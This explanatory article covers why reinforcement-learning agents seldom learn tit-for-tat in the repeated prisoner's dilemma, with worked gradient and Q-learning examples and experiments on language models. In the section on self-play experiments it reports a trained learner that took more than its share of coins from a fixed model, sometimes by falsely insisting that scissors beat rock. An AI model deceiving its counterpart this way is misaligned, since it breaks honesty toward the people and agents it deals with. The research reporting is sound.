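# Why reinforcement-learning agents rarely discover tit-for-tat, and how tournaments and team rewards change what they learn

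## Tit-for-tat and the learning agent

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose, simultaneously and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation can benefit a player because today's move can change what the other does tomorrow. Tit-for-tat is a simple rule for the repeated game in which a player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and biologists, economists and computer scientists have studied it ever since as a model of how cooperation can survive among self-interested players.

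In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. These agents rarely discover tit-for-tat, even though it is very short and can sustain a great deal of cooperation. Two agents that each maximise their own reward usually end up defecting on each other permanently. Some agents do learn to cooperate, but they cooperate regardless of what the other player does, which observers can easily mistake for tit-for-tat.

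### The game and its repetition

A convenient version of the dilemma, the donation game, has two numbers in it. A player who cooperates pays a cost c and thereby gives the opponent a benefit b, which is larger than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. ("Opponent" here just means the other player, friendly or not.) With b = 2 and c = 1, one player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
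|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

In a single round, defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does. But each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If they take turns exploiting each other, each averages 1/2 per round, which is less than they would get by both cooperating.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the same incentives in one of the standard machine-learning experiments on the subject. Its payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2 are the four numbers above with 2 subtracted from each, which doesn't change how any strategies compare.

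In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same pair plays many rounds. Researchers usually model an uncertain ending with a discount factor γ, the probability that another round follows each one. A payoff t rounds ahead therefore counts only γ^t as much as a payoff now, and the expected length of a match is 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, which gives an expected length of 25 rounds.

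It matters that the players don't know which round is the last. If they both knew, each should defect in that round, because the other could not retaliate. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Real players do not always follow the argument that far. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had language models play matches that they were told would last ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth.

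### Five strategies written as numbers

A strategy is a rule that picks a move for every possible history. Most of the famous ones need only the last round. A player with one round of memory can find itself in four situations, which two letters describe, the player's own last move first: CC, CD, DC and DD. One probability of cooperating for each situation, plus one for the opening move, fixes the whole strategy. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gives the classic strategies as such lists:

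| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | (p, q) | r = p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q | (1, q) | 1 − q |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | none |

All of them except always-defect normally open with cooperation.

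The first four strategies ignore the player's own last move, so two numbers describe them: p, the chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after it defected. Such strategies are called reactive. The difference, r = p − q, measures how much the opponent's behaviour affects the player's. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call it the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for the two unconditional strategies, always-cooperate and always-defect.

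Generous tit-for-tat exists because players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting until another accident. Their average payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. Generous tit-for-tat breaks this cycle by cooperating after a defection with probability q. But too much generosity rewards defection. Over a long match against generous tit-for-tat, an opponent that always defects collects 2q per round, while one that always cooperates collects 1, so defecting is the better reply once q rises above 1/2 (in general, above 1 − c/b).

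Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated, because that earned it a payoff of 1 or 2, and changes its move if the opponent defected. It therefore tries cooperation after mutual defection, but keeps defecting after defecting against a cooperator. Its response depends on its own last move as well as the opponent's, so no (p, q) pair can express it.

### When cooperating with tit-for-tat pays

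Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating in every round earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). Defecting in every round earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating does at least as well when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, that is, when γ ≥ 1/2.

The agent could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. Its payoffs are then 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, with a discounted total of (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²). Steady cooperation earns 1/(1 − γ), which is at least as much when γ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for steady defection. At γ = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 10, alternation about 5.8 and steady defection 2.

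The thresholds agree for a reason that covers every other plan too. Each act of cooperation costs the player 1 now and buys one act of cooperation from tit-for-tat in the next round, worth 2γ today. Adding these trades up, any plan whatever earns

2 + (2γ − 1) × (the discounted number of rounds in which the player cooperates),

where the leading 2 is the value of tit-for-tat's friendly opening. If γ is above 1/2, every cooperation adds to the total and the best plan is to cooperate always. Below 1/2 every cooperation subtracts from it. For general payoffs the dividing line is γ = c/b.

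Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so for γ ≥ 1/2 neither can gain by switching to another strategy. That makes the pair a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Two always-defect players are also in equilibrium, at any γ, because a player who cooperates with always-defect loses 1 and never gets anything back. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use this pair of equilibria to illustrate the equilibrium selection problem. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, but equilibrium theory gives no reason why learners should arrive at it.

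Against tit-for-tat, always-cooperate earns exactly as much as tit-for-tat does, because the two rules make identical moves against an opponent that never defects first. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) state the more general result that, in long matches without discounting, some unconditional strategy is among the best replies to any reactive strategy. They reason that payoffs in games like this one add up, so only the share of rounds in which each player cooperates matters, and a reactive opponent's share depends only on the player's own. A player with an elaborate memory therefore earns what a player cooperating at random with the same frequency would earn, which is a weighted average of what always-cooperate and always-defect earn. One of those two must do at least as well as the average. So a single reactive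 opponent, however strongly it reciprocates, can make cooperation profitable without making conditional cooperation more profitable than unconditional cooperation.

### How a learning agent turns reward into behaviour

An agent's policy is the version of its strategy that the learning algorithm adjusts. In this game, the policy can be the five probabilities described above. Larger problems need a neural network that takes the situation as input and outputs the probability of each action. Most work in this field uses one of two families of algorithm.

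Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly. The agent plays a batch of matches with its current policy. For each move it made, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from that round on and compares the sum with a baseline, roughly what the agent usually gets from that situation. It then shifts the policy a little so that moves with better-than-usual sequels become more likely and the rest less likely. In symbols, the parameters θ of the policy π change by

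Δθ = α · Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − Bₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

averaged over the batch, where aₜ is the move in situation sₜ, Rₜ the discounted reward from then on, Bₜ the baseline and α the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that choice more probable. Because Rₜ includes later rounds, an opponent's retaliation does enter the sum. It enters along with the luck of everything else that happened in the match, which is one reason why the batches are large (4,000 in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues). With only one round of memory, the expected reward also has an exact formula, and researchers can then have the agent follow its slope with no sampling at all.

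Q-learning keeps a table of estimates instead. The entry Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent expects if it makes move a in situation s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each round, with reward R and new situation s′, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way toward fresh evidence:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The agent usually picks the move with the higher estimate but occasionally picks at random, so it keeps learning about the other move. Against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent with γ = 0.9, the table should settle at the following values. After the agent has cooperated, cooperating again is worth 10 and defecting 9.2. After it has defected, cooperating is worth 8 and defecting 7.2. Cooperating is worth 0.8 more in both cases, so the agent learns always-cooperate and keeps cooperating even when tit-for-tat has just punished it. Against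 always-defect, cooperating is worth −1 and defecting 0, so the agent learns always-defect.

In both of these examples the opponent's policy is fixed. In self-play, learners train against copies of themselves or against each other, and every agent's policy changes while the others adapt to it. An independent learner does not account for this. It maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues describe the resulting problem as non-stationary. Estimates such as the 10 and 9.2 above are correct only while the opponent keeps reciprocating, and by the time an agent has learned them, the opponent's policy may already have changed.

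Agents rarely discover tit-for-tat because of how they learn, not because they lack memory or computing power. If every entry must be 0 or 1, there are only 32 five-number tables, and tit-for-tat is one of them. Foerster and colleagues trained the same five-number policy with two learning rules. Independent gradient learners learned to defect, while a rule that anticipates the opponent's next learning step produced tit-for-tat in most runs.

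### How to tell whether an agent has found tit-for-tat

The most direct test for tit-for-tat is to read the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. A table stores these probabilities as five numbers. With a network that has one round of memory, the experimenter can present each situation in turn and record the output. An agent that plays tit-for-tat should show values near 1 in the opening round and whenever the opponent last cooperated, and near 0 whenever the opponent last defected.

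Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, count a pair of agents as having found tit-for-tat if they earn more than 80 per cent of the best joint reward and each cooperates with probability below 0.65 after a defection. They say the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and also report the underlying probabilities. The second cut-off is lenient enough to include agents whose reciprocity is too weak to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player. A pair playing (1, 0.6) would pass it, but in the game with b = 2 and c = 1, a steady defector earns 1.2 per round from such a player, while a cooperator earns 1.

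Some policies, such as those of networks that take in the whole history of a match, have no short table to read. Experimenters can instead play these agents against opponents whose behaviour they control. Tit-for-tat loses 1 to a constant defector in the first round and defects from then on, and it always cooperates with a constant cooperator. The test needs both opponents because always-defect passes against the defector and always-cooperate passes against the cooperator. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this test on agents with full memory. Agents trained with their new method almost always cooperated with each other and defected with high probability against a hard-coded defector, which rules out both unconditional strategies.

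Even the two-sided test can be ambiguous if one records only averages. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/2 cooperates in half of its rounds against a constant defector and in all of them with a constant cooperator. Win-stay lose-shift has the same averages, because it alternates against the defector. Forcing one defection against the constant cooperator separates the two strategies, because generous tit-for-tat immediately returns to cooperating while win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting.

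A high rate of cooperation, which many experiments report first, is weak evidence that agents have learned tit-for-tat. Two always-cooperate agents and two tit-for-tat agents produce the same record of unbroken cooperation, because neither pair ever faces the defection that would reveal the difference. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, where five commercial language models each played ten-round matches against themselves. Several classic strategies often fitted the same ten moves equally well. A model's own previous move was generally a better predictor of its next move than its partner's previous move was. An agent that repeats its own moves can cooperate for a whole match without responding to its partner at all.

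Splitting the cooperation rate by the opponent's last move, as Affonso did for 25 language models, is a clear improvement because it estimates p and q from play. It can still mislead if the data come from agents that have settled into pairs. Suppose half the pairs always cooperate and half always defect. In the pooled data, every move matches the opponent's last move, which looks like perfect tit-for-tat, although no agent is responding to anything. Affonso's design partly guards against this by including matches against fixed opponents, such as constant cooperators and constant defectors. These opponents' moves don't depend on the agent's, so if the agent behaves differently against the two, that is evidence that it is responding to the other player.

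## Why selfish learning moves toward defection

An independent learner learns to cooperate only if cooperating raises its own reward, which in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on how strongly the opponent reciprocates. Wolfe and Plotkin worked out the exact condition for reactive strategies, each described by a pair of probabilities (p, q). Two new learners rarely reciprocate strongly enough to meet it, so both learn to defect. The same algebra shows that when the opponent does meet the condition, the learner is pushed toward unconditional cooperation rather than tit-for-tat.

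### What an extra act of cooperation earns

Let x₁ be the fraction of rounds in which the learner cooperates over a very long match, and x₂ the same fraction for the opponent. The opponent cooperates with probability p₂ after the learner cooperated and q₂ after it defected, so

x₂ = p₂x₁ + q₂(1 − x₁) = q₂ + r₂x₁,

where r₂ = p₂ − q₂ is the opponent's degree of reciprocity. The learner gains b whenever the opponent cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself. Its average payoff per round, π, is therefore

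π = bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

The first term, bq₂, is what the learner would get by never cooperating at all. The second term gives the value of its own cooperation. Each extra unit costs c and brings back br₂, because the opponent returns only a fraction r₂ of it. If r₂ is greater than c/b, more cooperation always raises the learner's payoff, and if r₂ is smaller, more cooperation always lowers it. This ratio, c/b, is the reciprocity threshold. With b = 2 and c = 1 it equals 1/2, which gives the following payoffs per round:

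| Opponent (p₂, q₂) | r₂ | Always defecting earns | Always cooperating earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), always-cooperate | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0), tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An opponent's friendliness does not affect which choice is better. The three opponents in the middle rows all cooperate half the time with a player that cooperates half the time, yet defection is better against one, cooperation is better against another, and the two choices do equally well against the third. Always-cooperate is the friendliest opponent in the table and rewards defection the most.

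In a match that continues with probability γ after each round, the opponent's response comes one round later and counts only γ times as much, so r₂ has to exceed c/(γb). For tit-for-tat, whose r₂ is 1, this is the condition γ > c/b from the previous section. With Foerster and colleagues' γ of 0.96, the threshold for r₂ rises only from 0.5 to about 0.52.

Biologists knew this threshold before Wolfe and Plotkin applied it to learners. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, cite as an established result that cooperation grows in an evolving population where everyone plays the same reactive strategy if p − q is above c/b. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) uses a threshold on p − q to divide strategies into those that reward a newcomer for always cooperating and those that reward it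 for always defecting. The "equalizer" strategies, against which every way of playing earns the same, lie on the boundary.

### Both probabilities move in the same direction

A learner can't set x₁ directly. It adjusts p₁, which applies in the rounds after the opponent cooperated, and q₁, which applies in the rounds after the opponent defected. Those two kinds of round make up fractions x₂ and 1 − x₂ of the match. A small increase in p₁ therefore adds x₂ times as much cooperation at first. The opponent returns a fraction r₂ of this extra cooperation, the learner responds to that with a fraction r₁, and so on, which multiplies the total effect by 1/(1 − r₁r₂). Multiplying again by the value of each unit of cooperation gives the two components of the gradient:

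∂π/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂π/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

Suppose a learner at (0.5, 0.5) faces an opponent at (0.6, 0.4). Both players cooperate in half of the rounds, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 0.2, so the common factor br₂ − c is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and each component of the gradient is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. A learning step of size 0.1 moves the learner to (0.47, 0.47) and raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.518. Against an opponent at (0.9, 0.1), the common factor is +0.6, and the same step moves the learner to (0.53, 0.53), which also raises its payoff to 0.518. In both cases r₁ stays at 0, so the learner earns more without becoming more responsive to the opponent.

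To approach tit-for-tat from a random start, a learner has to raise p and lower q. No single reactive opponent can teach it to do that. The fractions x₂ and 1 − x₂ are never negative and 1 − r₁r₂ is positive, so both components take their sign from br₂ − c. The learner raises both probabilities or lowers both. If the opponent makes each move at least occasionally, the learner carries on to always-cooperate in the first case and to always-defect in the second. (A learner that meets several different opponents adds up their gradients, and the sums for p and q can have opposite signs.)

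The result depends on strategies being reactive. A player that also remembers its own last move has four probabilities to adjust, and LaPorte and colleagues showed that these need not move together. They took 6,561 evenly spaced strategies with one round of memory, in a game where the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, and calculated each one's gradient against a copy of itself. Despite the high benefit, all four probabilities fell at 3,269 of the strategies, about half. All four rose at 1,424, and the signs were mixed at nearly all of the others. In 536 cases the gradient pointed toward win-stay lose-shift, with cooperation rising after mutual cooperation and mutual defection and falling otherwise. Their counts imply that fewer than 5 per cent of the strategies had a gradient with the signs that lead toward tit-for-tat, so longer memory makes a direct move toward it possible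 but uncommon.

### What happens from a random start

New policies usually respond very little to earlier moves. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) drew each parameter from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, then converted it to a probability with a sigmoid function. The resulting probabilities are all close to 0.5, and two of them typically differ by about 0.035. Hutter's payoffs correspond to c/b = 1/3, so the reciprocity needed to make cooperation worthwhile is nearly ten times what a learner typically starts with. Because each learner's opponent hardly reacts to its moves, each finds that defecting gives a higher payoff.

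For two identical learners, one can follow the whole path. When both play (p, q), the fractions x₂ and 1 − x₂ stand in the ratio q to 1 − p. The changes in p and q therefore have that ratio too, and if the steps are small, the quantity

(1 − p)² + q²

stays constant. This is the squared distance between the learners' strategy and the point (1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. The pair moves along a circle centred on tit-for-tat and never gets any closer to it. The threshold only decides which way round the circle they go.

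In the game with b = 2 and c = 1, players who start at (0.5, 0.5) move down the circle to about (0.29, 0). The degree of reciprocity, p − q, rises only from 0 to 0.29 as q falls faster than p, and both players end up always defecting with each other. Cooperation grows only if p − q starts above 0.5, which is true of just one-eighth of all possible (p, q) pairs.

The circle is exact only for learners that adjust the two probabilities directly in tiny steps. Using a sigmoid changes the shape of the path, but each probability still moves in the same direction. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that, with steps of ordinary size, two or more identical learners that start below the threshold stay below it, and neither p nor q ever increases. Their proof requires a learning rate η with ηb ≤ (1 − c/b)², which means η ≤ 0.125 in this game.

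### Reciprocity stops receiving a signal

The gradient for p contains the factor x₂, the opponent's rate of cooperation. When both players cooperate half the time, p and q receive equally strong signals. When the opponent cooperates in one round out of a hundred, the signal for q is 99 times as strong as the signal for p.

Wolfe and Plotkin calculated an extreme case in which the opponent tries to defect every round but cooperates by mistake once in a thousand. The learner's q then falls 999 times as fast as its p, so p has lost little more than 0.001 by the time q reaches its minimum. A learner can therefore reach almost complete defection with a fairly high p left over from its random start. Its table would show a weak form of reciprocity, but the learner never gets to use it, and its reward does nothing to strengthen it. The faint remaining signal pushes p down, because the opponent is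 still below the threshold.

Sampling makes this worse because a policy-gradient learner can learn about p only from rounds that follow the opponent's cooperation. If the opponent cooperates once in a thousand rounds, a batch of a thousand rounds contains about one such example, and chance outcomes in the rest of that match can easily outweigh its effect on the update. Random variation in the updates doesn't get a pair of learners out of mutual defection either. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random disturbances to each learning step, an isolated pair still ended up defecting against each other.

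### Self-play experiments

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) gave the learners several advantages in an early test with neural-network methods, reported in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their two policy-gradient agents could condition on both players' last moves, which is enough memory for tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger, a strategy that stops cooperating once anyone has defected. The agents began every match as if both had just cooperated. Each match had a 0.05 probability of ending after each round, so matches lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received a temptation payoff w, which the experimenters varied, and the cooperator lost 1.5w.

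Cooperation emerged reliably only when the temptation to defect was so small that cooperating was the better move in a single round, whatever the other player did. The game was then no longer a social dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the failure to cooperate by arguing that constant mutual defection often has a larger basin of attraction than policies that maintain cooperation, meaning that more starting points lead to it.

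Their payoffs gave beginners a stronger incentive to defect than those in the running example. With w = 2, a player facing a random opponent gains 1 by defecting if the opponent cooperates and 3 if the opponent defects. The average gain is 2, twice that in the game with b = 2 and c = 1. But the learners could also have earned far more through reciprocity than they did. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation would have earned 20 per match and steady defection 2.

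Language models, which have learned from human writing, often cooperate before any training on the game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, with each copy maximising its own reward. They left out the game's name and labelled the moves A and B so that the models could not simply repeat what they had learned about the prisoner's dilemma. Every model began with an average reward above that of mutual defection, then drifted toward defection. In a later run, the agents also played against stored earlier versions of themselves. All three repetitions ended at a reward of 1.0, the mutual-defection level, while agents trained with a method that takes the opponent's interests into account averaged 2.96.

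This fits the threshold, which depends on how conditional the opponent's cooperation is, not how often it cooperates. If a model keeps cooperating after its partner defects, the partner learns to defect.

Piche and colleagues also trained learners against fixed opponents in a game where two players divide coins over several rounds. Private rock, paper or scissors hands determine whether a coin is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and the players exchange messages before proposing a split. Both do best in the long run if the player who values the coins more takes them all each time. Against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, a much smaller learner began to take more than its share after about 50 training steps, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. Against fixed agents with a policy resembling tit-for-tat, the same learning method produced cooperation.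 One can't read c/b directly from this game, but the comparison shows that selfish learning can lead to cooperation when the opponent makes it the more profitable choice.

### Why neither learner goes first

Reciprocity helps a player by changing how others behave. If the others don't yet respond to it, an agent that tries reciprocity gains nothing and may lose points by cooperating when nobody cooperates back. No agent therefore has a reason to learn reciprocity before the others do.

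In the gradient, cooperation benefits player 1 only when br₂ − c is positive, and this factor does not contain player 1's own reciprocity r₁. Suppose player 1 has reached (0.9, 0.1) by luck while player 2 is still at (0.5, 0.5). Player 1 earns 0.5 per round, the same as it would earn by also playing at random. Its reciprocity has made cooperation beneficial for player 2, whose gradient is now +0.3 for both probabilities. Player 1's gradient is −0.5 for both, because player 2 doesn't reciprocate.

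Both players then change their strategies at the same time. If each takes steps of size 0.1, player 1's degree of reciprocity drops below 1/2 after seven steps. By then player 2 cooperates about 65 per cent of the time, but almost regardless of what player 1 did last. Player 1 therefore still has no reason to cooperate, and player 2 is about to lose its reason to. Had player 1 kept its strategy fixed, player 2 would have gone on to full cooperation and player 1 would have gained. An independent learner can't take that later gain into account, because its gradient treats the opponent's policy as fixed. This is also true in self-play against an exact copy. Even a reciprocating opponent would give player 1 a reason to cooperate, but not to do so conditionally.

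Evolving populations can escape defection in a way that a pair of learners cannot. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe how tit-for-tat can spread among defectors. A tit-for-tat player loses once to each defector it meets and then defects, but two tit-for-tat players cooperate for the whole match. If matches are long, a few such meetings outweigh the losses. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* puts the probability that a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors takes over the population at 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected if strategy made no difference. This process requires complete tit-for-tat strategies to appear by mutation and then meet each other. A gradient learner changes its probabilities only a little at a time, and a learner in a pair always faces the same partner.

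### Drift among cooperators

If two agents do arrive at tit-for-tat, perhaps because the experimenter started them there, they cooperate in every round. Either would earn just as much by switching to always-cooperate, so the reward does not favor staying with tit-for-tat.

In the gradient, x₂ is now 1, so the component for q is zero, just as the component for p is zero among defectors. LaPorte and colleagues showed that with a full round of memory, once players always cooperate after mutual cooperation, the gradient on their other three responses is also exactly zero. Random variation in training can then change how an agent would respond to a defection. The change has no effect on the agent's reward until somebody defects, and then it lowers the reward.

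Occasional mistakes restore a learning signal for q, but that signal moves the learner away from tit-for-tat. An opponent playing tit-for-tat has a degree of reciprocity of 1, well above the threshold, so the learner gains by cooperating more even after a defection, and so avoids long exchanges of retaliation after a mistake. But as q rises toward 1/2, the learner's own degree of reciprocity falls toward the threshold, below which the opponent gains by defecting.

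Hutter observed a decline of this kind in a related game. The players met for a single round, but each could predict how the other would respond to it and answer that predicted move as tit-for-tat answers a past one. Hutter started pairs of ordinary gradient learners close to such a policy. They acted on their prediction about 95 per cent of the time, and when they did, they cooperated with probability 0.95 if they predicted cooperation and 0.05 if they predicted defection. Over 100 runs, the pairs cooperated at a high rate at first, but cooperation began to decay after a few hundred learning steps. The learners had come to rely less on their predictions and to cooperate unconditionally more often. That weakened each one's incentive to reward the other's cooperation, and they also became less likely to answer cooperation with cooperation.

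How far this goes may depend on how a policy stores its probabilities. Two identical learners that adjust p and q directly and start from (0.95, 0.05) follow their circle up to about (1, 0.07), where they still punish nearly every defection. Hutter's learners used a sigmoid, which makes a probability change more slowly as it approaches 1. In the repeated game, that would leave p almost stationary just below 1 while q kept climbing. By the same calculation, the pair would reach about (1, 0.5), which is at the threshold.

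A similar sequence occurs in evolving populations. According to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, always-cooperate easily invades a population of tit-for-tat players because it copes better with mistakes, and defectors then quickly undermine the unconditional cooperators.

Wolfe and Plotkin studied a group of identical gradient learners that all play generous tit-for-tat with a degree of reciprocity of exactly c/b. If every learner becomes more forgiving by the same amount, however small, cooperation is no longer worthwhile for any of them. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that, under the same limit on the learning rate as before, the learners then never return to generous tit-for-tat.

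## When Q-learning agents cooperate, and by what strategy

Q-learning can escape the slide into defection seen in policy-gradient learners. When a Q-learner's value estimate for cooperating overtakes its estimate for defecting, its response switches in one step from almost always defecting to almost always cooperating, without passing through the weak reciprocity at which gradient learners get stuck. Two Q-learners that each maximise only their own reward sometimes end up cooperating, but usually not by playing tit-for-tat.

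In an early study, Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that Q-learners learned the best reply to tit-for-tat but had more trouble with another learner, whose behaviour kept changing. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that this study did not vary the parameters of the game. Later work has shown that the outcome depends heavily on those parameters.

### How the estimates go out of date

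With one round of memory, a Q-table has eight entries, two for each of the four situations. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, an agent that had just cooperated with tit-for-tat valued cooperating again at 10 and defecting at 9.2. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and the opponent now switches to always-defect. In situation CD the agent cooperates, loses 1, and updates its table:

Q(CD, C) ← 10 + 0.1 × [−1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10] = 9.8

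Against always-defect, cooperating once more and then defecting forever is worth −1. The agent's estimate for cooperating should therefore have fallen by 11, from 10 to −1, but it fell by only 0.2. This is partly because the learning rate is small, and partly because the update uses the table's value for the next situation, which is also an outdated 10. After five such losses the estimate for cooperating is about 9.0, so the agent starts to defect, even though its estimates for both actions are still far too high.

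The value for defecting is still 9.2, because the agent updates only the value of the move it makes. Under the usual ε-greedy rule, it explores by picking a move at random with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, it makes the less favoured move in 5 per cent of rounds, so that move's value mostly reflects how the opponent behaved some time ago.

More exploration would keep the Q-values more up to date, but it also weakens reciprocity. Exploring at rate ε multiplies a player's degree of reciprocity by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 0.95 after its opponent cooperates and 0.05 after its opponent defects, so its degree of reciprocity falls from 1 to 0.9. If both players explore all the time, neither responds to the other, and defection is the only sensible strategy to learn.

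### Which strategies can last

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out where such learning could come to rest. Leaving aside the opening move, there are 16 strategies with one round of memory and no randomness. For each one, they calculated the value of every move against a copy of the same strategy, then checked whether the strategy always chose the more valuable move. Only always-defect, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger can pass. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, give the conditions in terms of b and c:

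| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Stable against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | always |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | if γ > c/b |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C | if γ > c/(b − c) |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | no |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | no |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | no |

Tit-for-tat fails because two players using it take turns defecting after a one-sided defection. A player that forgives the other's retaliation restores mutual cooperation at once and earns more whenever γ is above c/b. Defecting is the better reply when γ is below c/b, and the two choices have equal value only at γ = c/b.

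Win-stay lose-shift punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. The defector gains c immediately and loses b − c in the next round. In the running example, b = 2 and c = 1, so the gain is 1 and the discounted loss is γ. Because γ is less than 1, win-stay lose-shift is not stable at any discount factor. Grim trigger is stable in this example for γ above 1/2, but Geng and colleagues found that it becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, win-stay lose-shift is stable whenever γ > 1/2, and in their simulations Q-learners reliably learned it where it was stable.

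### From always-defect to win-stay lose-shift

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can reach the stable cooperative strategy even if they start by always defecting. The proof requires optimistic starting values, meaning the Q-table initially overestimates the agent's future rewards.

For example, suppose b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and both players share one Q-table and never explore. After mutual defection, the table's initial values are 6 for defecting and 5 for cooperating; after mutual cooperation, they are 13 and 12, respectively. The table also initially favours defection after CD and DC.

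1. Both players defect and receive 0. Each round multiplies the entry for defecting after DD by 0.99, and after 19 rounds it drops below 5. The players now cooperate after mutual defection.
2. After that cooperation they defect again, because the table still favours defection after CC. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is the lose-shift strategy. The entry for defecting after CC falls from 13 to 12.2 and then to 11.6, below the 12 for cooperating.
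3. They now cooperate after CC as well. The entry for cooperating there rises toward 20, the value of permanent cooperation, and the policy stops changing.

The result is win-stay lose-shift, a reciprocal rule but not tit-for-tat. But in this version the players never learned to retaliate. They always chose the same move as each other, so CD and DC never occurred, and the rule to defect after either outcome is left over from the initial always-defect policy.

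Bertrand and colleagues also proved that agents that explore reach either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability if exploration and the learning rate are small enough. In simulations with γ = 0.6 and a benefit from cooperating nine times its cost, little exploration and a low learning rate made cooperation likely, while too much exploration eliminated it. A neural-network version trained for 500 iterations against a random player and then against itself. For part of training it cooperated after one-sided defections, and it learned to punish them only around iteration 6,000.

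Neither learner gains by being the first to switch from mutual defection to cooperation, but players who share a table always switch in the same round. Bertrand and colleagues call this self-play assumption the main limitation of their analysis. They note that cooperation still emerges most of the time in simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, where each player learns separately. Those players move between several strategies but on average mostly play win-stay lose-shift.

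### Learning rate, exploration and the discount factor

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that a high weight on future rewards, a low exploration rate and a small learning rate favour cooperation. The fluctuations in the title arise because agents learn from a finite sample of play, in which chance makes one move look better or worse than it is.

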